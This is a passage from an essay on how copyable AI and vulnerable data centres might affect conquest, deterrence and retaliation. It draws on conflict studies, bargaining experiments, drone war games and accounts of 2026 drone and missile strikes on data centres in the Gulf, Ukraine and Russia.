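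The last reason is military productivity, since educated soldiers can make and use better weapons. This can make a country both harder to attack and more dangerous as an attacker. AI could also do either, and a stolen copy could give the advantage to the other side.

The correlation doesn't show which of the four is at work, and something else could make countries both educated and peaceful. Educated countries also tend to be rich, trade a lot and have strong allies. Data on militarised conflict usually count threats and shows of force along with battles, so a study of this kind is better evidence about disputes in general than about conquest.

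Ekmekci, a political scientist who studied disputes among developing countries from 1951 to 2000, found that economic development, but not democracy, made peace more likely. The result held for different measures of conflict, democracy and development. It is at least consistent with Francis's finding, but development includes factories and roads as well as skills. If AI made a country richer while making its people's skills less valuable, we couldn't tell from these studies whether it would become more or less peaceful.

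### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Higher incomes give people a reason to keep their jobs instead of joining an armed group, but they also leave more to steal. These effects usually occur together, but Colombia's civil war allowed the economists Dube and Vargas to separate them. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), a draft of an article published in 2013, they expected the first effect to dominate where production needs many workers, as with coffee, and the second where it needs expensive machinery and few workers, as with oil.

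"Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict" (Dube and Vargas, 2013) uses records of more than 21,000 violent episodes between 1988 and 2005 to track how violence in about 900 Colombian municipalities changed with world prices. A fight in one Colombian town hardly affects the world price of coffee, so if the two are linked, the violence is unlikely to be causing the price changes. The comparison also accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, such as terrain.

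Coffee prices fell 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. By the draft's estimates, the average coffee-growing municipality then had 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries, 8 percent more clashes and 6 percent more casualties than it would have had without coffee. Wages there also fell, which made fighters cheaper to recruit.

Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 13 percent in the average municipality that produced oil and 27 percent in the average one that transported it. Local governments received more oil revenue, and armed groups took some of it. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Thieves drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it the flute.

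The pattern held for other exports. Violence fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco rose, and increased when coal and gold prices rose. Dube and Vargas also checked satellite images for signs that farmers had switched from coffee to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and found none. These checks make the explanation more convincing than a comparison of coffee and oil alone would.

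Like an oil field, a data centre earns a great deal with few workers, so a rise in the price of computing time would increase what an armed group could steal without raising local wages much. But the effects of oil prices on violence in Colombia were modest. The price of oil more than doubled, and attacks in oil-producing areas rose by about an eighth.

Armed groups in Colombia could also profit from oil without running the industry. They drilled into pipelines to steal oil or took tax money, while the companies kept pumping. A group that occupied a data centre could extort the centre's local taxes or electricity payments, but customers' fees might go straight to a bank abroad. To earn more, the group would need to operate the machines or threaten to destroy them.

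The comparison fails altogether if software does the fighting. The results from Colombia depend on fighting taking more labour than pumping oil. A higher oil price makes oil more worth seizing but barely raises the cost of recruits. If an army ran on compute, a higher compute price would raise both the value of what it could seize and the cost of attacking. The higher price would make war more attractive only if fighting used less compute, relative to other inputs, than the rest of the economy did.

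### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Violence can deprive a society of both skilled people and equipment. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimated separately how each kind of loss affected research. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. He could use these events to estimate the effects because neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to how well a department was doing.

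Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, where a standard deviation measures how much output normally varies. Losing 10 percent of its physical facilities to bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The more important difference for deterrence is that the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run, while the effect of the bombing disappeared.

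Unlike a human research organisation, one that consists of software and chips would take longer to recover from losing its hardware than from losing its researchers, so an attacker who wanted lasting damage would have more reason to target the hardware.

The sizes of the two effects are less likely to carry over. Much of the science of that period needed little equipment, and a physicist whose laboratory burned down could still think. A program can't run without a computer, so losing 10 percent of the machines could reduce the work done by about 10 percent. Much of human science now also depends on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

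Germany was able to rebuild its buildings because the work took common materials and ordinary labour. A country that imports its chips may be unable to replace them. Germany's loss of scientists also differed from the loss of a program, because many of those it dismissed went on to work in Britain and the United States, giving its enemies their skills.

Ukraine has lost both scientists and research buildings to Russia's invasion. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10 percent, that 22 percent of top universities suffered physical damage, and that about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. These figures don't show how much of the fall in papers came from the loss of scientists and how much from damage to buildings. They do suggest that most leading scientists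 stay in a country under attack, as most French workers did, so an eventual conqueror would capture more of them than the argument from flight assumes.

### Other reasons why conquest declined

Skills were only one of many things that changed after 1945. Brooks lists several that made war less attractive to advanced states: nuclear weapons, more destructive conventional weapons, public opposition to war, dependence on trade, norms against the use of force, and better reconnaissance, which helps defenders. *A Modern Peace?* (2016) adds that industrialised states gain more by investing at home than by conquering others. That explanation would become stronger if AI sped up growth, for the same reason that a state can gain more by waiting than by seizing a rival's compute.

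Outsiders did more than the conquered populations to make the conquests Liberman studied fail. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japan's expansion led to war with the United States. Soviet control of Eastern Europe helped to bring about NATO and a costly arms race. A writer in Times Higher Education considered it misleading to call such conquests profitable without counting these costs. Outsiders also ended Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out within seven months.

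A nuclear power can threaten the same retaliation for an attack on its data centres as for an attack on its cities, though an enemy may doubt that it would risk nuclear war over computers. The norm against conquest has a similar gap, because it protects borders, and sabotage and the theft of software copies leave borders unchanged. States that would unite against an annexation might do much less about a stolen model or a wrecked substation.

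### Why the histories and the statistics disagree

Skill made countries more valuable to conquerors in Liberman's cases but made conflict less likely in Francis's data. Both can be true because the case histories begin after a conquest, while the statistics also cover cases where no war started. Skilled countries may be profitable to hold and still be safe because they are hard to defeat, have powerful allies, or have little wish to fight.

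The two world wars are strong evidence that education is not enough to prevent war. Germany, France and Britain had some of the best-educated populations in the world in 1914 and 1939. They stopped fighting one another only after 1945, when nuclear weapons, American alliances and freer trade arrived within a few years of each other. A statistical study can try to allow for each of these, but it has few independent cases to work with.

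The evidence that conquest yields less when the population is skilled is weaker than many people assume. The best support is Waldinger's research on scientists, but it was their own government that dismissed them, not an invader. Brooks's reasons for expecting smaller gains are plausible but mostly untested. France is evidence against the claim, since it handed over more than half of its output in 1943 while its workers stayed in their jobs. But the French case can't show how a modern software firm or research laboratory would perform under occupation.

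The evidence that attackers respond to the cost of fighting is better. Cheaper recruits led to more violence in Colombia, and Coe and Markowitz found that conquest diverts enough resources from other uses to make it unprofitable for productive states. Copying may therefore affect the chance of war more by changing the attacker's costs than by preserving what the attacker wants to seize. If programs and robots did the fighting, an attacker would give up machine time instead of people's working lives. War would then be cheapest for a state whose computers had little profitable work to do, just as Colombia's armed groups found recruits more easily when coffee prices fell.

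## Experiments and war games: losing machines instead of people

An army of machines would spare an attacker the deaths of its own people, which have helped restrain governments in the past. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) predicted that this would make wars more frequent but less decisive. No country has ever fought without human combatants, so he had to rely on bargaining theory and on past wars in which one side was far better equipped. Experiments with students, military officers and the public provide evidence on parts of his argument.

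### Why destroyed machines may not settle a war

Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion. A mugger who knocks a man out and takes his money is using conquest, while one who demands the money is using coercion, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. Conquest suits tangible things such as land, but a change of policy needs the other side's consent. Chips are also tangible, so as wealth moves from skilled people to hardware, an army can seize more of it.

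Robots would also make it cheaper to occupy captured territory. Patrols and checkpoints need many people, and Gartzke thinks this expense helped end European colonialism. In his slide presentation *Democracy and Robots*, he suggested that cheap automated occupation could bring a second colonial era. He made an exception for knowledge work, which rulers have to reward because they can't force it out of people. That exception would matter much less if software did the knowledge work.

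Coercion may become harder, because a country that loses a battle between robots can build more robots instead of giving in. In 1991 a coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks, but Saddam Hussein did not leave Kuwait until a ground army drove him out. When machines are lost instead of people, each side also learns less about how much the other is willing to suffer, so disputes may drag on.

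For this reason Gartzke expects more attacks on civilians. In Somalia in 1993, a warlord's forces killed 18 American soldiers, and President Clinton decided to withdraw. If the United States had sent only machines, the warlord would have had to give up or find Americans to kill somewhere else. The stronger side can also be tempted to attack civilians. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the losses of trench warfare. Their crews could seldom hit a factory, and they ended up bombing cities. Gartzke also credits the atomic bombs with Japan's surrender, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

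The winner of a robot war could attack the factories that build the robots instead of killing civilians. Gartzke doubts that this would be enough, because a country with no army can still reject the winner's terms. His doubt is less convincing for a country whose economy depends on its machines, since losing its chip plants and data centres would take away its income as well as its army. The pressure to kill civilians therefore depends on whether the losing government values its people more than its hardware.

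Some machines may also be too valuable to risk. Britain and Germany kept their battle fleets mostly in port during the First World War. Gartzke suggests that automated forces of similar importance might deter war, or lead states to send human soldiers instead. The second is plausible if robots need scarce chips that could earn money elsewhere.

### Laboratory contests over a shrinking prize

Bargaining theory implies that attacks become more tempting if copying preserves more of what an attacker wants. In *The costs of conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) tested a version of this with 108 students at George Mason University. In each round, pairs of players competed for a prize worth 100 experimental dollars. Each player bought up to five units of arms, saw how many the other had bought, and chose to share the prize or fight for it.

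If both chose to share, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms and paid for those arms again in every round. If either chose to fight, a computer picked a winner, with odds that depended on each side's arms. The winner kept whatever was left of the prize in every round and paid nothing more for arms, while the loser got nothing. Each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

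In one version, a fight always destroyed 10 of the prize. In the other, it destroyed 10 for every unit of arms the two players had bought. Suppose each player buys three units at 10 each. Sharing gives a player 50 − 30 = 20 a round, or 80 over four rounds. In the first version, a fight leaves a prize of 90 a round. An even chance of winning that for four rounds is worth 180, or 150 after paying for arms once, which is more than sharing gives. In the second version, a fight leaves only 40 a round, so fighting is worth 50 after paying for arms, which is less than sharing gives.

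| What a fight destroyed | Price of a unit of arms | Average units bought per player | Share of the prize a fight would destroy at that average | How often players chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 3.85 | 10% | 72% |
| Always 10 | 30 | 2.65 | 10% | 70% |
| 10 per unit of arms | 30 | 1.99 | 40% | 55% |
| 10 per unit of arms | 10 | 3.03 | 61% | 38% |

Players chose to fight about half as often when a fight would destroy most of the prize as when it would destroy a tenth. One player could start a fight alone, so the share of pairs that fought was higher than these percentages. If partners chose independently, about 92 percent of pairs in the first row fought, and about 61 percent in the last.

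Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between arms and destruction. But that link also raised the amount destroyed from 10 to about 60, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the link from the effect of greater destruction. This hardly matters for the question of copying, because copying would leave a larger surviving prize. It is more worrying that players in the last row often fought even though sharing usually paid more. Seven of the 60 students who played that version fought in every match.

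Cheap weapons made fighting less common when more arms meant more destruction, because players bought more of them. They made no clear difference when the damage was fixed. Cheap robots might therefore deter an invasion if they would wreck the data centres that the invader wanted, but not if they mainly destroyed one another. The evidence on prices is less reliable than the rest because the experimenters counted any loss as zero. This rule affected players facing expensive arms about 30 percent of the time, which made gambling safer than it should have been.

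An experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden comes close to testing a remote lock. The loser of a fight could destroy some or all of the contested resources before the winner collected them. When players met only once, this could reduce the effort they put into taking from each other and leave them better off overall. Players who met repeatedly sometimes stopped fighting, often after a violent start. To stop, they first had to make themselves vulnerable and decline to take a defeated opponent's resources. An automatic lock might deter more reliably than the risk that a loser will destroy the resources out of spite, because the attacker would not have to guess whether the loser would do it.

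Abbink (2019) studied an attack more like sabotage, in which the better-armed player could pay for a strike that removed almost all of the victim's ability to earn and all its ability to retaliate. A balance of weapons was effective in keeping the peace, and deterrence was stronger when players could not see how many weapons the other had. Hidden reserves of hardware might discourage a saboteur in the same way. Profitable trade made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily stop the players from arming.

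All of these games involve small sums. The students in the first experiment earned an average of $20.97, plus $7 for turning up, in sessions of about two hours. The games show that people respond to destruction roughly as the theory predicts, but they don't show how a president would weigh the loss of a city.

### Who avenges a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria. One pair of incidents can't show that the pilot made the difference, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran a war game in which little varied except whether the aircraft had a pilot.

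He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the others did.

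The sample is tiny, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If having a crew on the aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed version is 1 in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite another attack, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later drones, or a show of force. Among those who had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and two teams planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, they chose targets carefully to limit casualties and talked more about preventing future attacks than about revenge.

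A Predator drone is also cheaper than a crewed MC-12, at just over $4 million compared with $17 million, but price was probably not the main reason for the restraint. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody was in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a bombing raid.

For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg presented a similar scenario to 1,609 members of the American public and varied what happened to the pilot. The table combines results from the versions with a weak and a strong adversary.

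| What the adversary shot down | Nothing, or a diplomatic protest | Economic sanctions | Show of force | Air strike on the missile site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot died | 22% | 31% | 20% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 24% | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 25% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Drone | 56% | 24% | 12% | 8% |

The rescued pilot is the most useful case for thinking about minds with backups. In that version, as in the drone version, the United States lost an aircraft and nobody died. Yet respondents were twice as likely to want an air strike as after the loss of a drone, and far fewer were content with a protest. In Lin-Greenberg's later survey, 158 American officers also favored milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. He suggests that shooting at a crewed aircraft shows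 a willingness to kill, whatever happens to the pilot.

By that reasoning, if the public thought of emulations as people, an attack on a city of them could provoke a demand for retaliation even if every one had a safe copy elsewhere. If Caplan is right that most humans would not see them that way, the attack might provoke little more anger than the loss of a drone. The same would be true of an attack on AI models that people regard as tools.

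### More attacks and milder answers

Responding to losses with restraint can encourage rivals to attack. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft. He also concludes in his dissertation that states launch military operations more often when they can send drones. States would then send replaceable machines into danger more often, attack them more readily and retaliate less forcefully when they lose them. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg describes these incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder" because they need not lead to wider military action.

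Whether this makes serious fighting more or less common depends on the size of each effect. In the public survey, support for an air strike was 3.3 times as high after a pilot's death as after the loss of a drone. If governments followed public opinion, replacing crewed aircraft with drones would lead to fewer retaliatory strikes only if rivals shot down less than 3.3 times as many drones as they would have crewed aircraft. Small clashes could become much more common either way.

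The restraint may also weaken over time. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. The drone in his game was easy to give up because the Air Force was already retiring its Predators. A data centre has few people in it, but it may hold chips that the owner can't replace for years. In 2026, governments had to decide how to respond to real attacks on data centres, with more at stake than a reconnaissance flight.

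All the players in Lin-Greenberg's seven games had American military experience. Elected leaders may think more about voters, and officers in other countries may have different rules about retaliation. The players also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly.

### Robots and the decision to attack

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, examines the decision to start a war using a game-theoretic model of major powers in confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make an attack more attractive by improving its chance of success, lowering the economic cost of the war, or increasing the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each adds only slightly to the incentive to attack.

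The same weapons can help the defender. The dissertation advises the United States to focus on technology that improves its chance of winning and makes mobilising cheaper, rather than on reducing the economic cost of fighting. If sending forces is easy and likely to succeed, a rival is more likely to believe that the United States would defend the third country.

The dissertation also tested whether using robots would make the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention, and found no significant effect. Moral arguments influenced support the most. This counts against the view that people approve of wars once their own soldiers are safe. But it is weak evidence about Russia's government, because the government can start a war without much public enthusiasm. People in an authoritarian country may also be careful about what they tell a pollster.

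American research points the other way. Lin-Greenberg cites several studies, including Walsh and Schulzke's book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, as evidence that Americans are more willing to send drones than crewed forces. Attitudes also differ between countries, so a result from one is a poor guide to another. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment that found more support for such weapons in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany.

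### The same damage by missile or by code

A saboteur may be able to disable a data centre with malicious code instead of a missile, and the choice could affect how the victim responds. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 study by Kreps and Schneider, who found that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The reason is unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

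Doubt about who was responsible might be part of the explanation, but it doesn't always lead to restraint. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that when an attacker can deny involvement, retaliation becomes more likely but less intense. A state that secretly sabotaged a rival's computers might then face frequent small reprisals instead of a war.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports on a study of cyber conflict that combined a war game with a survey of 800 people recruited online. Most respondents were cautious. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted to go further. These figures don't show what the same people would have chosen after a bombing, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison by Kreps and Schneider.

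A saboteur can't count on this caution if the damage is large. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory, Part II* describes a survey experiment in which support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the perceived severity of a cyberattack, with no clear line between mild and severe attacks. The type of target mattered less than the fact that an attack had happened. Respondents preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and supported escalation only under some conditions.

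If the public's demand for revenge depends on how severe an attack seems, stealing a copy of a model may provoke very little of it, because every service that runs on the model still works. The theft of a leading model's weights could be a greater strategic loss than the destruction of a building, but a government that wanted to retaliate would first have to persuade voters that they had lost something.

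## Observed attacks: data centres in the wars of 2026

In 2026, armed forces attacked working data centres in two wars. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia stepped up strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September, and Ukraine retaliated in October. The owners' reports of what they could restore provide some direct evidence of how well copies protect a society that runs on software. Most of the software at these sites did ordinary jobs such as email, banking and navigation, but it needed hardware and backups just as an AI worker would.

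### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March, in the first days of the Iran war, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said it had chosen Amazon because the company supported the American military.

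Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power and network connections. A customer with copies in two zones should survive a fire or power failure in one. Keeping copies in two zones protected customers in the UAE, because Amazon permanently lost data in only one of the three zones there. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and took the whole region offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation that its multi-zone services could not withstand this much damage.

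Copies in neighbouring zones protect well against accidents because accidents seldom happen together. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of burning down in a year, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. But an enemy who attacks all three on the same night, with a 50 percent chance of destroying each, has a one in eight chance of destroying them all.

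On 15 September, six months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore what they had kept only in the one UAE zone or only in Bahrain. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions. Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes Amazon's advice to leave.

Money is unlikely to explain the delay. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, or about $600 million a day, mostly on infrastructure. Rebuilding a $1 billion data centre would use less than two days of that spending. Delivery times for equipment are a more likely cause, along with the risk that Iran would hit the new machines too.

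### From Kyiv to Yandex

Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres intensified in mid-September. On 23 September an attack on a Kyiv site disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Two days later Russia damaged a data centre owned by the telecom company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. An attack the next day forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

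Ukraine answered on 8 October with a strike on Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The resulting fire injured nobody but shut down the whole site. During the day, disruption spread from Yandex's file storage and email to a bank, a mobile operator and the national railway. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that some of the later failures may have come from Yandex's attempt to shift work onto its remaining servers. The company warned customers that it might not have capacity for new work. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reported that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal.

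Drones then hit Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point as saying that the Kaluga site is Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. By 18 October Ukraine had also struck an unfinished Sberbank site and a data centre belonging to the social network VK.

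| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Iran | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | One UAE zone and the Bahrain region beyond recovery | Most customers resumed elsewhere; no reopening date by September |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Site damaged | Services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down | Television broadcasts interrupted |
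| 8–11 October | Ukraine | Yandex: Sasovo, Kaluga, Vladimir | Two sites halted, several modules of the third disabled | Most services back by November; about six months to replace equipment |
| By 18 October | Ukraine | Sberbank (unfinished) and VK | Both sites hit | Not known |
| 19 October | Russia | Datagroup, second strike | Site destroyed beyond repair | Services continued from backup sites |

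The exchange continued in December. Russia's defence ministry announced on 7 December that it had struck a data centre in Kharkiv that served the Ukrainian army, according to *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

These strikes were cheap compared with what they could destroy. Suppose Ukraine sent 100 drones at $50,000 each against the Kaluga site, or $5 million in total. At roughly $10 million per megawatt, a site of that size costs $630 million to build, excluding servers. Ruining a tenth of it would cost Yandex $63 million. The attack would then be worthwhile for a government that valued each dollar of Russian loss at eight cents. For the hypothetical missile strike on the territory worth 100, the equivalent figure was about thirty cents.

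### What the owners got back

Yandex announced on 10 November that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud. It could not recover the other 2.84 percent, because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) uses the company's figures for 2025 to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. That may be too high, because the Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the percentages as shares of the data that the strikes affected, which would be less than all the customer data in the cloud.

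Whether data survived depended largely on who was responsible for copying it. Yandex automatically kept files uploaded to its cloud storage in four zones, but it left customers to back up their virtual machines (the rented computers on which they ran their programs), and some never did. Yandex has since made backups the default for new virtual machines.

The weights of a valuable AI model are among the data least likely to be lost this way. Meduza's estimate of the lost data is 50,000 times the size of a two-terabyte model, so storing a few distant copies of such a model costs its owner almost nothing. The records an AI worker builds up on the job, such as customer files and half-finished projects, take more space and change constantly, so backing them up is easier to neglect.

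Replacing the machines took longer than restoring the data. The newspaper Kommersant reported an expert estimate that replacing Yandex's damaged equipment would take about six months. The facilities hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, and customers were already using nearly 90 percent of the available cloud resources. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they suggest that spare capacity was only about as large as the capacity lost.

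The most valuable chips seem to be undamaged. Connor Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations on 16 October that the strikes would set Russian AI back. He was assuming damage to Yandex's three supercomputers, whose Nvidia A100 chips Russia can't easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them. The company had a reason to reassure investors, since it was about to withdraw its revenue forecast, but a false claim would be hard to keep up once customers and engineers expected the machines to work.

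If Yandex was telling the truth, a determined owner can evacuate a supercomputer in less than three weeks. Martin's point that data centres can't move when threatened therefore applies more to the buildings than to the chips. The move still interrupted computing, and backups can't recover the lost time. Two of the supercomputers had been at Sasovo, which stopped operating on 8 October, and Yandex was still setting them up elsewhere on 26 October, so they had probably done no work for 18 days.

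Customers without copies lost data permanently, while for those with distant copies the only long-term loss was hardware, and that loss has so far lasted months.

No attacker in either war tried to seize a data centre. They struck from far away with drones and missiles, and none had troops in a position to take the sites. In these strikes, fire, water and power failures spread damage well beyond the point of impact, so an invader who fought over a data centre might capture many ruined servers, although troops trying to keep the machines intact would fight differently.

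### Ukraine's records abroad

Ukraine had used copying as a defence four years earlier. Ukrainian law barred ministries from storing data in commercial clouds until parliament changed it about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian diplomats in London to list the records most worth saving. Within days Amazon was sending suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland.

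Amazon said that by June 2022 it had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data out of Ukraine, including government, university and bank records. Microsoft, which also took in Ukrainian data, reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre, and credited the transfer of data abroad with keeping the state working. Both companies sell cloud services, so they had an interest in making these claims, but the logic is sound. Russia could no longer destroy the records with missiles unless it attacked a data centre in another European country, probably a member of NATO.

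Copies abroad protected Ukraine's information but not its network connections. The strikes of September 2026 cut off households because they hit routers and switches, which have to be near the people they serve. Distance also protects less against malicious code than against physical strikes. In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia took the justice ministry's registers offline for weeks.

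### What the attackers wanted

Governments gave military reasons or called their strikes retaliation, but the targets suggest mixed motives. Russia's defence ministry said on 26 September that Ukrainian data centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for the army, which would make the strikes an attempt to weaken Ukraine's military. The next day it joked about the whole population's access to the internet, posting a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports.

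The choice of targets fits disruption better than denial. NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists web hosts, internet providers and a video platform among the damaged companies. The founder of one web host thought Russia wanted to hurt businesses and spread panic. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia aimed to cut off the networks that carry air raid alerts. Some of these companies may also have served the army, so the ministry's claim could be true of particular buildings without explaining the campaign.

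Disruption can be a means of coercion. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, saw Russia's campaign this way and thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). There is no sign that the coercion worked. A Ukrainian presidential adviser said the strikes could not cut the country off from the internet completely, and Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex.

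Kyiv called its strikes retaliation. Benson (2026) points out in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that they also fitted a campaign already under way against the infrastructure of Russia's largest companies. The Sberbank site was unfinished and served no customers, so hitting it couldn't interrupt payments, but it could delay computing capacity that Russia expected to have later. Russia is too far behind in AI for such a delay to affect the global race much, and Kyiv did not present the strikes as an effort to stop a dangerous AI project.

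Iran punished the United States without having to reach American territory, and put pressure on two governments that host American business, by hitting an American company's property in the UAE and Bahrain. In October Iran's security chief tried to deter further fighting by warning that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if it resumed.

### Whether fear of retaliation held anyone back

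Ukraine hit Russian economic targets such as warehouses and oil refineries for months before it began targeting data centres. The delay may have reflected a tacit limit of the kind Schelling described, in which each side spared the other's data centres as long as its own were safe. Ukraine may equally have thought that refineries mattered more. Russia had shown little respect for such a limit when it targeted a government data centre at the start of the invasion.

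If there was a limit on strikes against data centres, fear of losing it did not stop Russia in September. Russia seemed to have more to lose from an exchange of such strikes, because many of the Ukrainian sites were rooms in office buildings, while Yandex ran some of the largest facilities in Russia. Russian leaders may have doubted that Ukraine could do so much damage. They may also have assumed that Ukraine would hit whatever it could reach anyway, so holding back would gain them nothing.

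Retaliation did not stop Russia afterwards either. Russia destroyed the second Datagroup site eight days after the last strike on Yandex, and it was still announcing attacks in December. Backups did not discourage it. Datagroup had kept its services running after the first strike, so Russia had reason to expect a second to achieve little, but it still used a ballistic missile.

These strikes are weak evidence about how states at peace would behave. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, and Iran was already under attack, so none of them risked starting a war by hitting a data centre. A threat of retaliation deters least when the side making it is already doing most of what it can. The strikes also can't show how many attacks the fear of retaliation prevented, because nobody announces the targets they decided to spare.

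The responses were at least limited in kind. On the day of the Sasovo strike, a former Ukrainian official wrote, "Two can play that game," and more strikes on data centres followed. That fits the war games in which officers responded more mildly to losing machines than to losing people. But Russian attacks were killing people in Kyiv throughout the same weeks, so it is hard to separate Ukraine's response to lost servers from its response to everything else.

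### Where to put the next data centre

The attacks changed where owners want to keep their machines. The Kyiv Independent, citing Kommersant, reports growing Russian demand for data centre space abroad, especially in Kazakhstan. Some companies are moving their services there, while others only want a place for backups. Ukraine used the same defence in 2022, and it depends on the enemy's reluctance to attack the host country. Iran showed no such reluctance in the Gulf, where it was willing to hit the countries hosting Amazon's sites.

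Owners can also spread their assets across several sites. After Ukraine bombed the large warehouses of the retailer Wildberries, the company divided its stock among smaller ones. Yandex told Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026) that it would put its three supercomputers at different sites, which it can do because each works on its own. Splitting a single supercomputer is harder, because training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and long distances between them slow the work.

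Owners are also trying to hide and fortify their data centres. Yandex has opened new zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, and officials in both Russia and the UAE are considering underground data centres. A few Cold War shelters in Europe already house servers. Burying servers would protect them from drones, but they would still need power lines and cooling equipment at the surface. These also reveal the location of a large site, so secrecy suits a small backup store better than a big AI cluster.

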